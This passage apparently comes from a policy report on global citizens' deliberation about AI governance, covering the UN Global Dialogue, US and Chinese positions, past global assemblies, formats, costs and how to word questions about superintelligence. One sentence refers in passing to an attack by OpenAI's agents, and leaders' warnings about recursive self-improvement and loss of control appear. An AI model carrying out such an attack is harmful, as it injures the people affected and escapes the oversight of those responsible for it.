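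That is true of the wording, which is a poor guide to what each government wants. Uruguay used rights language when it spoke for itself but dropped it when it delivered the bloc's statement. The bloc's text was probably what all its members could accept. It includes requests for human oversight, respect for international law and safeguards against discrimination, but the Group of 77 (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue", and its main requests are for training, technology, money and stronger institutions.

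The submissions also differed on priorities. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (developing the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI) first. Most other groups put safety first, Tanner and colleagues report. The rankings reflect only the views of those who chose to make submissions, and "safety" can cover anything from deepfakes to the loss of human control.

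Governments have an understandable reason to put access first. According to the scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A minister from a country with no such machine may reasonably think that others will decide the pace of development, and ask for what her country can actually get. A host that answers only to governments will therefore tend to put access at the top of the agenda for a citizens' process, even if most other people would start with safety.

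### The United States and China

The United States let the resolution creating the scientific panel and the Dialogue pass in 2025 but soon opposed both. It objected when the UN launched the Dialogue that September, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China.

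US votes on military AI show the same change. The United States supported a resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It explained its opposition by saying it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". In June 2026, a State Department official said the government still saw value in coordinating on real-world harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

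The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, to the Geneva meeting, which more than 60 ministers attended. Aneja and Gupta therefore go too far when they write of America's "absence". Both Tanner and colleagues and Richardson (2026), in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, record a speech in which Strickland promoted the adoption of AI and said that companies often understand its development better than governments do.

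China takes nearly the opposite view of the UN and wants it to be the "main channel" for governing AI. Its ambassador in Geneva also defended each country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, which was presumably aimed at Washington (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). But China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments, and noted that no Western country had joined.

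The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. A public deliberation hosted by either group would look like an attempt to recruit members. But governments other than the United States and China don't always choose between the two. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and its president went to Shanghai the next month for China's AI conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

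The two powers have meanwhile begun to talk directly. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that it had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent warned against illusions about the countries' differences but planned to take the talks further in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

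The agenda is short and practical, like the one that led the nuclear powers to their 1963 test ban. It shows that Washington objects more to UN authority over AI than to discussing AI with a rival. But in these remarks Bessent described a conversation between two governments, with no role for the public or other countries.

### What governments agreed on

*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN Innovation Network, outlines four areas of "emerging convergence" listed in the co-chairs' summary. The first is that AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. The second is that closing the gaps between countries will take sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These are the co-chairs' own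 observations, and they seem to overstate the agreement on human rights, which many statements left out.

Child protection has wider support. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a child safety pledge at the opening, the EU discussed the subject at length in its statement, and the G7 group of rich democracies had adopted a declaration on it in June.

Access to AI was the other common theme and, according to EJIL: Talk!, the one most likely to produce actual commitments. AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also calls for "inclusive adoption", which would bring customers to the companies behind it. Aneja and Gupta dispute the premise that more access is always good, because it ignores who profits and whether AI works in development projects at all. Their objection is a fair challenge to a rushed purchase of school software, but it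 is less persuasive as a reply to developing countries that want the skills to judge such software for themselves.

According to Richardson's notes, several leaders, including the president of Ireland, warned that top AI companies were approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. These leaders argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds. But the four areas of convergence include neither this warning nor limits on the most powerful systems. A citizens' panel on children's safety would therefore find many governments ready to listen, while a panel on the pace of AI would raise a subject on which the Dialogue has not reached even a loose agreement.

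### Complaints from civil society

In a joint assessment, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups praised the co-chairs but said that too few women and Indigenous people were heard, and that governments and others had too few chances to talk directly. Some of their requests are routine and would be easy to grant: help with visas, two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way to contribute for people who cannot attend or do not get to speak. African delegates had complained that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of such meetings.

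Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs acknowledged at a separate event the next day that the process had not yet reached some people. People at that event also wanted to know how outsiders' contributions affect the results. With more than 1,500 submissions and a short summary, it is hard to tell whether a particular comment made a difference.

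Aneja and Gupta go further, arguing that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of AI's harms, and that the UN should now work towards mandatory disclosure by companies and limits it can enforce. In their view, the Dialogue rarely identified who was responsible for a harm and largely left out domestic surveillance and the use of AI in war.

UN officials reply that their members will not agree to that much. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, saying that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's technology agency, said that binding global rules are essentially out of reach in the present political climate. They are probably right about the next year or two.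 But that does not excuse the visa problems or the lack of feedback on submissions, which the organisers could address before May without a treaty.

Another dispute is over who sits on the AI for Good Global Commission, which people easily confuse with the Dialogue. The ITU's head, Rwanda's president and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce launched it on 2 July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, leaders of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, but nobody from civil society or universities. An open letter objected that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". One signatory, the child safety researcher Sonia Livingstone, said that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear when a technology harms them.

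In the commission's defence, its job is to widen access and build trust, not to make rules. It is modelled on a broadband commission that the UN set up in 2010, but that precedent is not very encouraging, since a quarter of the world's population is still offline. The practical mandate also does not explain why the commission includes a chip manufacturer but no teachers' union. Leaving out critics did not bring in the two most important governments, those of the United States and China.

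### Taking part in a closed society

A worldwide deliberation without Chinese citizens would leave out the public of the second-largest AI power. Inviting them is not enough, because someone in Chengdu who thinks her government should slow its AI programme must also be able to say so, in front of strangers and perhaps a camera, without fear for her job or family. The same problem arises in any country where people get into trouble for criticising the authorities.

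The risk of speaking openly depends on the subject. People may talk quite openly about whether a hospital should use AI to read scans, because officials may want to know what they think and nobody's authority is at stake. It is much more dangerous to discuss state surveillance, military AI or whether the national strategy is wise. A host could therefore collect honest answers on some topics and cautious ones on others, and readers of the final report would be unable to tell them apart.

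A host can partly protect participants by keeping their names from officials, letting them use pseudonyms online and holding a secret ballot at the end. It can also put the same questions to a separate anonymous sample. If 60% of that sample wants stricter limits on surveillance but only 10% of the assembly says so, something other than the quality of the arguments probably explains the difference. None of these measures protects anyone if the government runs the recruitment or can monitor the website.

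A local government in an authoritarian country may want to know which clinic or road its residents prefer, and can learn that from a deliberation it controls. But such a deliberation is not evidence that people freely support national policy. Official delegates are no substitute for citizens either, since they may be politically controlled, as the Chinese delegation at Pugwash was.

If a host can't offer participants in a country reasonable protection, it should leave the riskiest questions out of the sessions there and publicly report the omission. This would leave gaps in the results, but a complete set of national results would be worse if some were staged.

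### Comparing the hosts

The UN is one possible host. Another is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will hold the next one in 2027. Willing states could also act together, as the 41 countries of the Freedom Online Coalition did when they issued a joint statement for the Geneva meeting asking for governance based on human rights (Media Rights Agenda, *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*). An independent foundation or the AI companies could organise a deliberation too.

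| Host | Who would join | Who could block it | Who would listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Almost every government, though the US only at a low level | No single state in a General Assembly vote, but members can narrow the mandate and large funders can withhold money | Many developing countries and the EU, probably not the US |
| AI summits | Governments and large companies, including the US | The country in charge that year, which shapes the agenda | National leaders, briefly, until the next host takes over |
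| Willing states | Citizens of the member countries, and others if their governments allow it | Members can leave, but outsiders cannot stop it | The members, if they promise to respond |
| Independent foundation | Citizens of any country that lets it recruit | Its donors, and governments that refuse access | Nobody has to |
| AI companies | Their users, and members of the public they recruit | The companies, which can drop a question or a project | The companies, mainly on how their products behave |

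The UN has the strongest claim to speak for everyone, and the 117 to 2 vote shows that the United States cannot stop the General Assembly from acting. But the United States can ignore the result, and most of the leading AI companies are American. An American administration that calls a UN discussion forum an overreach is unlikely to welcome a UN world assembly.

The summits are better placed to reach the American government. Michael Kratsios led the American delegation in New Delhi, though he rejected global governance of AI in his speech there (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also recalled that Vice-President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. Each summit's emphasis can shift with its host and its most powerful guests, so a two-year deliberation that begins under a sympathetic government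 might report to an indifferent one.

Companies could easily pay for a deliberation, but the public trusts them least, and they have so far preferred to ask about their products rather than how fast they develop AI. A foundation avoids that conflict of interest if its money doesn't come from the AI industry. However, no government has to respond to the results, and the foundation may struggle to raise enough money, as the organisers of the planned world assembly on genome editing did.

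The most promising arrangement is probably for an independent organisation to run the deliberation and a small group of states to pay for it. Those states should come from different geopolitical camps and promise in advance to respond to the recommendations. Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu have already backed the Global Citizens' Assembly, and adding a country like Kazakhstan, which deals with both Washington and Beijing, would make the project harder to dismiss as Western. The organisers could then present the results at the UN Dialogue and the Swiss summit without needing prior approval from either.

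The United States and China would only have to let their citizens take part in the assembly, not sponsor it. That is a much smaller concession than accepting the UN's authority over AI. China might still refuse, or insist on choosing the participants. The organisers should settle whether Chinese citizens can take part, and who selects them, before they call the assembly global.

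## Choosing a format: one world assembly, many local meetings or an online platform

Organisers of a worldwide deliberation must choose between giving a few people a lot of time and many people a little. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate gave each of its 100 members 68 hours. World Wide Views, a series of national meetings, gave almost 10,000 people one day in 2015. If that day included six hours of discussion, the total across all participants was nearly nine times the Global Assembly's, but each person had less than a tenth as long to learn about the subject and reconsider their views. An online platform can reach far more people, often for only a few minutes each. Most experience with these formats comes from deliberations on climate change, food and the internet, all of which change more slowly than AI.

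### The Global Assembly of 2021

The assembly's 100 members came from 49 countries and were chosen by lottery, first of places and then of people living near them. They met online between 7 October and 18 December, mostly in groups of four to six, to discuss how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Each member had a community host, a local organisation that arranged an internet connection, translated the materials and interpreted live on Zoom so that members could speak their first language. The assembly's clearest achievement is still to have shown that it could be done. Mellier and Wilson, who were among the organisers, recall that most of the experts they heard from beforehand thought such an assembly was impossible.

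The assembly had little chance of influencing COP26 because its first session took place less than four weeks before the summit opened. Members presented their People's Declaration on the summit's opening day but approved the final version only on 18 December, after the summit had ended. An organiser admitted to researchers that governments do much of their negotiating well before a summit starts. The declaration was also too broad to be of much use to negotiators working on specific text, such as a paragraph about coal. Members called for citizens to help enforce the Paris Agreement on climate and for ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, to become a crime.

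According to *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025), the organisers expected coal and other fossil fuels to be prominent at the summit but decided, after some debate, not to suggest the subject to members. Telling members which decisions were still open would have informed them without pushing them towards a conclusion. The organisers also did not seek a formal endorsement from the UN climate convention, because they feared that powerful institutions would take over the project. This kept the assembly independent, but it also meant that nobody had promised to respond to it.

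Neither the summit nor any government formally endorsed the recommendations. António Guterres and other senior figures praised the assembly, but they endorsed the idea of consulting citizens without committing to act on what the citizens said. Mellier and Wilson themselves think it fair to assume that the institutional impact was limited. Conway-Lamb and colleagues add that few civil society groups had heard of the assembly, so it lacked allies to campaign for its proposals.

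At the start, about 70% of members expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference, but after the summit only a little over half did. The organisers later acknowledged that they had raised members' hopes too high. The personal effects were better, as the share of members who said they understood one another's perspectives and concerns very well rose from 28% to 60%, and almost all felt that others respected what they said.

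*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), the main evaluation, draws on surveys, observation, transcripts and 48 long interviews. It is external but not fully independent. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, another evaluator had taken notes in a discussion group, and their research centre in Canberra was a founding partner. Several of the same researchers wrote the 2025 study of influence, so the two works should not count as separate confirmations. Still, both describe the project's failures openly, so these ties probably did not lead the researchers to flatter it.

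Curato and colleagues found that members learned a lot but deliberated less than the organisers had hoped. Many treated the sessions as a course, with the facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates. The members came from very different backgrounds but expressed a fairly narrow range of opinions. Hardly anyone questioned whether climate change was real or challenged economic growth. The experts may have narrowed the discussion, and poor translation may have prevented some members from expressing themselves fully. A similar assembly on AI might gather people from 49 countries and still not hear from anyone who wants to stop development or anyone who wants no new rules.

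Holding the assembly online made it affordable, but it also meant members faced power cuts, weak connections and, in some places, the danger of travelling to a host's office in the evening. The evaluators recommend using simple technology where possible and planning the process around the most disadvantaged participants. They deliberately interviewed mainly disadvantaged members, so their report has less evidence on how the assembly worked for everyone else.

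The organisers also offered free materials so that anyone could hold a community assembly. More than 400 organisations registered, and 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part. Mellier and Wilson see this as evidence of demand. But that is about three participants per registered organisation, so many organisations probably never held a meeting. The project also lacked a good system for collecting and analysing the meetings' conclusions. Holding thousands of local meetings on AI would require paid organisers and a way to combine the results, as well as free materials.

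### The food and climate assembly of 2026

The permanent Global Citizens' Assembly held its first worldwide session on food and climate. Its 105 members, from about 60 countries and territories, met online for 14 three-hour meetings between 17 January and 14 March 2026, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). As in 2021, the basic design used a lottery, local hosts and small groups arranged by time zone. The organisers gave regions threatened by climate change slightly more places than their population justified. They had members discuss the present food system first, then the one they wanted, and finally the steps and trade-offs involved in getting there.

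Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* explains that the global assembly is small because serious discussion is harder in a larger group. The organisers hope that local assemblies will involve more people. Anna Mbabazi, a Ugandan farmer who was a member, continued the discussion in her village afterwards. A local meeting is more promising when it starts with a former member than with a booklet from abroad, because the member can explain the process from experience.

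The members agreed on 22 calls to action, each with at least 85% support. They wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable methods, whereas most now reward scale. They also called for governments to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming, and they rejected the idea that shoppers should carry most of the burden of change. These calls are much more specific than the 2021 declaration, and a finance ministry could work out how the subsidy proposal would affect its budget.

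The results come from *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026), an article by Rich Wilson, whose foundation helped to organise the assembly. He reports that support for the position on forests and livestock shifted by 29 percentage points during the deliberations, even among people from livestock-farming communities. If the final figure was at least 85%, initial support must have been between 56% and 71%. A majority would then have become a near-consensus, which is less dramatic than persuading a group that was mostly opposed. Wilson says that nobody engineered the shift, but only an independent study of the speakers, materials and transcripts could confirm this.

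A coalition that includes Brazil, which held the presidency of the UN climate talks, endorsed the assembly, and the organisers intend its calls to feed into those talks. The assembly finished about eight months before the next November summit, a much better schedule than its predecessor had in 2021. The new assembly's proposals were also clearer, but Wilson does not report that any government has accepted a call or promised to answer one. So far it has had no more visible effect on policy than the 2021 assembly.

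### Many meetings, and mass consultation

World Wide Views, which began in 2009, held many local meetings instead of one world assembly. By 2015, before the Paris climate summit, it had grown to almost 10,000 participants in 76 countries, or about 130 per country. Participants deliberated for a day with others from their own country, which avoided the need for interpreting between continents. A larger group in each country also makes national results easier to compare. A world assembly of 100 may include only one person from a medium-sized country, whose opinion cannot be treated as the country's.

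Conway-Lamb and colleagues, however, do not count World Wide Views as a global citizens' assembly, because it lasted only a day and participants did not deliberate across borders. They also note that research on it has mostly examined how it worked and what participants concluded, rather than its place in the wider system of climate governance. This leaves its influence on the Paris Agreement unclear, although its scale is well established.

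We, the Internet, a 2020 project on the future of the internet, also relied on many separate meetings. More than 5,000 people took part in over 70 dialogues. If a meeting in one country collapses, the others can continue. But this format depends on dozens of organisers presenting the same material fairly, which is hard to check centrally.

Asking very large numbers of people for their views, without discussion, has a weaker record. The UN consulted citizens while drawing up the Sustainable Development Goals of 2015, and Dryzek, in his foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, calls those consultations "haphazard and largely inconsequential". Dryzek is not a neutral judge, since he was one of the first theorists to propose a global citizens' assembly. But Britain's GM debate supports his doubts. Although it collected more than 36,000 completed forms, the respondents were not typical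 of the public, and ministers did not have to follow their views.

Large numbers matter politically, because a minister can dismiss 100 people more easily than a million. The Conference on the Future of Europe tried to get both mass participation and informed deliberation by combining citizens' panels with an open online platform. A platform used this way can collect arguments and experiences that the panels would otherwise miss, but organisers should not present its vote totals as informed public opinion.

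### Five designs for AI

*Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, by Davies, is the most detailed comparison of formats for global deliberation on AI. Connected by Data worked on it with Iswe and Kiito, using interviews and workshops held in mid-2024. It compares five designs: a citizens' review of an AI summit, an independent world assembly, a distributed dialogue, an online platform, and a body that adds AI questions to other assemblies.

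Reviewing a summit gives citizens a definite audience, a date and probably a document to work on. They could, for example, read a draft agreement on testing advanced models and tell governments what was missing. Outsiders could then compare the draft with the final text. But governments choose the subject, so if the summit is about investment, citizens may spend four days on that when they would rather discuss loss of control.

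This design could be tried at the 2027 summit in Switzerland. In March 2026 the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry held a workshop with Iswe and Connected by Data on a "citizens' track" for AI, a public process that would run alongside official meetings (Connected by Data (2026)). A similar track for climate began at the UN summit in Brazil in 2025. The workshop does not commit the Swiss government to answering any recommendations, but few governments have shown as much interest.

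An independent world assembly can set its own agenda, including whether companies should build superintelligence at all, and it makes people from rich and poor countries justify their positions to one another. But its independence means it has no guaranteed audience, as was the case for the 2021 assembly. *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* and the later *Where next for global climate deliberation* both treat the 2021 assembly as grounds for a larger and more permanent role for citizens. The 2021 assembly shows that organisers can bring such a group together, but it is poor evidence that governments would listen.

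In a distributed dialogue, groups in many countries discuss the same questions separately and a central team combines their answers. This reaches more people than a single world assembly and lets each meeting use local examples, such as call-centre work in Manila or crop advice in Kenya. But the team has to decide whether "more control of AI" means the same thing in Manila as it does in Kenya. Participants don't see the combined report until it is finished, so those who disagree with the team's interpretation can't object before then.

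*A Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance* presented a plan for a dialogue on AI, with a timeline covering 2024 and 2025. The dialogue was to support several processes, including the UN's Global Digital Compact and the AI for Good initiative. If one process stops accepting input, the dialogue can still inform the others, but each institution may assume that another will respond. Naming one lead institution for each question would reduce that risk.

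Online platforms are the quickest format to open to the public and can run continuously. Anthropic used one for its 2023 experiment, in which people voted on rules without discussing them with one another. Platforms exclude people without a reliable internet connection, and an organised campaign can flood an open platform with supporters. They therefore work better for finding arguments than for settling a dispute.

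The last design would create a body that pays existing assemblies to spend time on AI. If a city has already recruited 60 residents to discuss health care, they could spend a day on the use of AI in diagnosis. The extra cost is low, and the assembly already has a commissioner who expects a report. But a panel on schools or hospitals has no natural reason to consider how fast companies should automate AI research, so the largest questions could go undiscussed however many panels took part.

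Organisers can combine these designs. A world assembly could spend its long sessions on two or three difficult questions raised by local meetings and a platform, then send its draft back to those meetings for comment. That would correct two weaknesses of the 2021 assembly: community assemblies had no clear way to contribute to the main one, and members did not know which decisions were open. The combined design would take longer and need staff in many countries, which a small foundation could not easily afford.

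### The argument for staying local

Stefaan Verhulst, a co-founder of New York University's GovLab, and Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, want local engagement on AI instead of a world assembly. Past technology disputes give their view some support. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could act on its review board's advice because it had authority over the laboratories, whereas the 2021 Global Assembly addressed the whole world and no particular body had to respond.

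Local panels also avoid many translation and connection problems, and they can use knowledge that outsiders lack. Participants in the March 2026 workshop wanted communities in the global South to have a voice, particularly where companies are building data centres. Residents can judge whether a data centre's jobs are worth the disruption, and their council may be able to refuse permission or demand something in return. One speaker stressed subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of government able to handle a decision should take it.

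Participants also argued about whether trying to "scale" public participation copies the thinking of large technology companies. Some preferred to reach more people while keeping each discussion deep. This is a reasonable warning against judging participation by the number of people involved, but it is not an argument against international discussion, since a world assembly of 100 people is smaller than many local consultations.

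Patel and Wilson argue the opposite, that power over AI lies at the global level and that national rules mostly respond to harms after they occur. They are right that no town can control the technology, but they overlook how much power particular governments have. Most leading AI companies are American, so the US government could restrict them without waiting for a world agreement, and California or New York can impose some rules of their own. An American citizens' assembly might influence AI development more than a global one because it would address a government with the power to act.

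Such an assembly would still leave out most of the people affected. Americans might decide that a faster pace is worth the risk because their companies will earn the profits, while people in Dhaka would share the danger but receive much less of the money. Separate local meetings would record this disagreement without requiring anyone to respond to it. In 2021, members from different countries came to understand one another's concerns much better, a benefit that a purely local process cannot provide.

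Verhulst and Chwalisz have the better argument about most of the AI decisions that people will encounter in daily life. A world assembly is worthwhile for the few questions that no single country can settle fairly, such as limits on superintelligence. Even then, it needs some governments to have promised to respond. Without that commitment, the same money would probably achieve more in a city that had made such a promise.

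### Cost and speed

Earlier global pilots ran on about $1 million. For an assembly of 100 members, that is $10,000 each to cover recruitment, hosts, interpretation, facilitators, pay and everything else. This is a low estimate of what a well-run assembly would cost. In 2021, the organisers received money later than they expected and had too little time and expertise to connect the assembly to the climate talks, and the translation was uneven. The evaluators' recommendations, including more languages, experts on call and support for members afterwards, would all raise the cost.

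The formats also differ in cost. The cost of a world assembly rises roughly in line with its size, because each extra member may need a host and an interpreter. A distributed dialogue can leave much of the expense to local organisers, which keeps the central budget small but favours countries where somebody can pay. Once an online platform exists, each additional user costs little. Adding AI to an existing assembly's agenda is probably the cheapest option, because another organisation has already paid for recruitment.

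Even a very expensive deliberation would cost little compared with the sums invested in AI. The $20 billion that xAI raised would pay for 20,000 assemblies at the price of the earlier pilots. Making developers wait for the result would cost far more than the meetings. South Korea's three-month pause on two reactors cost an estimated $88 million, and a pause at several AI companies would cost much more. Saving a few hundred thousand dollars on interpreters is therefore not worthwhile if it gives governments an excuse to dismiss the results.

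Time is a more serious constraint, although every process in the table finished the sessions themselves within about three months.

| Process | Participants | Time in session | When the sessions took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Views, 2015 | Almost 10,000 | One day | One day |
| Shin-Kori, 2017 | 471 voted at the end | An orientation and a three-day final session | 16 September to 15 October |
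| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 | 68 hours | 7 October to 18 December |
| Belgian AI panel, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | February to April |
| Swiss AI assembly, 2025 | 40 | Four days | Two weekends in November |
| Food and climate assembly, 2026 | 105 | 42 hours | 17 January to 14 March |

Preparation causes most of the delay. The permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in September 2024, drew the locations for its food assembly a year later and held the first session in January 2026. Patel and Wilson had hoped to start on AI around then, but the assembly discussed food and climate instead. In March, Iswe and Connected by Data were still planning a position paper on why a citizens' track for AI should exist and how it would work.

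If an AI assembly had followed the food assembly's timetable, it would have finished in March 2026, four months before the attack by OpenAI's agents. The attack would probably have changed members' views on whether existing safeguards were good enough, though perhaps not their views on whether people should have more control over AI. Asking them again would have required new sessions.

A permanent network would help more than shorter sessions. Organisers could keep the hosts and interpreters under contract, recruit members for a year and call them back for a weekend after an important event or before a summit. Some members could leave every few months so that the group did not become insiders. The first long meeting would give members time to learn the subject and decide what they cared about, and later meetings could deal with a new model or accident within weeks. This would cost more than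 a single pilot because organisers would pay for the network even in months when nobody met.

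## Setting the question, including questions about the far future

In any format, the question organisers ask limits the answers they can get. The Belgian panel on AI had to consider the next five years and made no main recommendation about superintelligence. South Korea's panel had to say whether to finish two nuclear reactors, and the president could act directly on its answer.

### Three levels of question

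Questions about AI can concern values, rules or particular uses.

| Level | Example | Likely output | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and vision | If AI could do most paid work, what would we want people to go on doing? | A statement of principles or priorities | Nobody directly, though it can guide later decisions |
| Rules and institutions | Who, if anyone, must approve a powerful new AI model before its release? | Proposals for a law, a regulator or a treaty | Governments and parliaments |
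| Particular uses | When, if ever, may our hospital let AI read scans without a doctor? | A decision, usually with conditions | The hospital |

Questions about values are the easiest for newcomers to discuss, but the answers are the hardest for anyone to act on. Because the Belgian panel produced a "vision", officials could praise all nine of its messages without accepting or rejecting any proposal. By contrast, a government has to accept, reject or openly ignore Edinburgh's proposed law on health data.

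However, answers about values last longer. The principle that people must be able to challenge a machine's decision about them applies to any future model, whereas advice on one scan-reading program may no longer apply once the hospital replaces it. A long process can cover both goals and the steps towards them. The food and climate assembly, for example, discussed the food system its members wanted and then how to get there. An assembly on AI could likewise agree on what it wants to protect and then write rules to protect it.

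### Who writes the question

Whoever commissions a deliberation usually writes the question, and the question tends to reflect their interests. Meta's forum on AI agents was based on the assumption that people want such agents, and the Belgian panel's questions were based on the assumption that AI would keep developing.

The wording of the question also determines which harms are considered. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly to give society time to adapt. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute replied that AI was already harming people, especially in marginalised communities. Connected by Data's *Nine considerations for effective global deliberation on AI* (2023) notes that this reply shifts the debate from making AI's answers match public values to regulating the economic conditions in which AI operates. A panel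 on loss of control would hear from different experts than a panel on who profits from automating call centres, and neither could easily cover the other's subject.

DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* sets out principles for organisers, based on close to 300 assemblies. One is that the question should be neutral, written in plain language and about a defined public problem. But people who disagree about AI often disagree about what the problem is, so choosing one already favours some of them.

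DemocracyNext's *Choosing and wording the question* (2023) sets a stricter test, under which an issue is unsuitable for an assembly if the organising group has a particular approach to advocate. That would disqualify many of the most likely sponsors, since the Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence and several AI companies want to build it. They could still reasonably pay for an assembly if they gave up control of the wording. A drafting group that includes both a supporter of a ban and a developer would probably catch most loaded phrases.

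Another option is to let participants choose the issues themselves, as members of the Swiss assembly did. This limits the organisers' influence but makes it less likely that an authority is waiting for the answer. As a compromise, the commissioner could name a decision it has to make, and participants could add one question of their own.

### Rewriting a question about superintelligence

Suppose a sponsor proposes this question: "Should humanity develop superintelligence safely and share the benefits with everyone?"

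Hardly anyone opposes safety or sharing, so most people will say yes, and the sponsor can then announce that the public supports superintelligence. The question also asks two things at once, so someone who doesn't want superintelligence built, but would want the gains shared if it were, can't say so. The word "humanity" obscures the fact that particular companies would do the building, and the question doesn't mention what might go wrong.

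A campaigner's wording can be just as leading. The question "How can governments stop companies from building superintelligence before it is too late?" assumes that governments should stop them, and leaves participants only the method to discuss.

To help with the repair, DemocracyNext's checklist advises against compound and yes-or-no questions and recommends including the trade-offs, if necessary in a short statement before the question. The checklist draws partly on *Framing the remit* (Carson, 2018), which took practical lessons from Australian juries on subjects such as the nuclear fuel cycle and a 30-year infrastructure plan. Carson's examples, however, are questions that an Australian city or state could deal with itself.

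A better version would be:

"Several companies are trying to build AI that would outperform people at almost all mental tasks. Such AI might bring cures for diseases sooner, and people might lose control of it. Waiting might reduce the dangers and would delay any benefits. When, if ever, should a company be allowed to build it?"

Participants can answer "never", "now" or "once outside testers have shown that people can shut it down". The more usual phrase "under what conditions, if any" would be ambiguous here, because "none" could mean either that companies may never build such AI or that they may build it without conditions.

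The new wording still assumes that such AI is possible and deserves a panel's time. The instructions should therefore add that participants may decide this is the wrong question and say what they would ask instead. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a distraction from the way employers use AI today could then put that view in the report. The option needs to be on the final ballot too, or the people who prefer it will be counted only as abstentions.

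DemocracyNext also recommends that the question closely match what the decision-maker will decide. The American government could ask when to license a company's project. A group of smaller states can't license projects in California, so it might ask what position to take at the 2027 summit in Switzerland.

The checklist's advice against yes-or-no questions is too strict as a general rule, because South Korea's panel chose between two outcomes and gave a useful answer. But construction of the reactors had already begun, and the government needed to know whether to continue. There are many more options for superintelligence, including delay, outside testing and public ownership.

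DemocracyNext suggests testing the question on someone outside the organising group to check that it makes sense. Because this subject is so divisive, organisers should also test it on one person who wants a ban and one who wants to build faster. If either cannot express their actual view in a written answer, organisers should revise the question.

### The long reflection

Some philosophers want humanity to debate the much larger question of what it should ultimately aim for. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", then hold a long reflection on its aims, and only then try to achieve its full potential.

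*What is existential security*, a post made up mostly of extracts from Ord's book, quotes his definition of existential security as a state in which "existential risk is low and stays low". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Keeping this risk low is very demanding because small yearly risks add up. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years (0.999^10,000). A 90% chance would require a risk of roughly 1 in 95,000 a year. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six.

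William MacAskill, who developed the idea with Ord, adds that people would by then have far better technology and understanding than today. They would keep as many options open as possible and would not yet spread to other stars. Ord guesses that the debate would be worth "centuries (or more)". MacAskill has talked of 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he considers almost nothing if humanity lasts for billions of years. As a share of a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours of an 80-year life.

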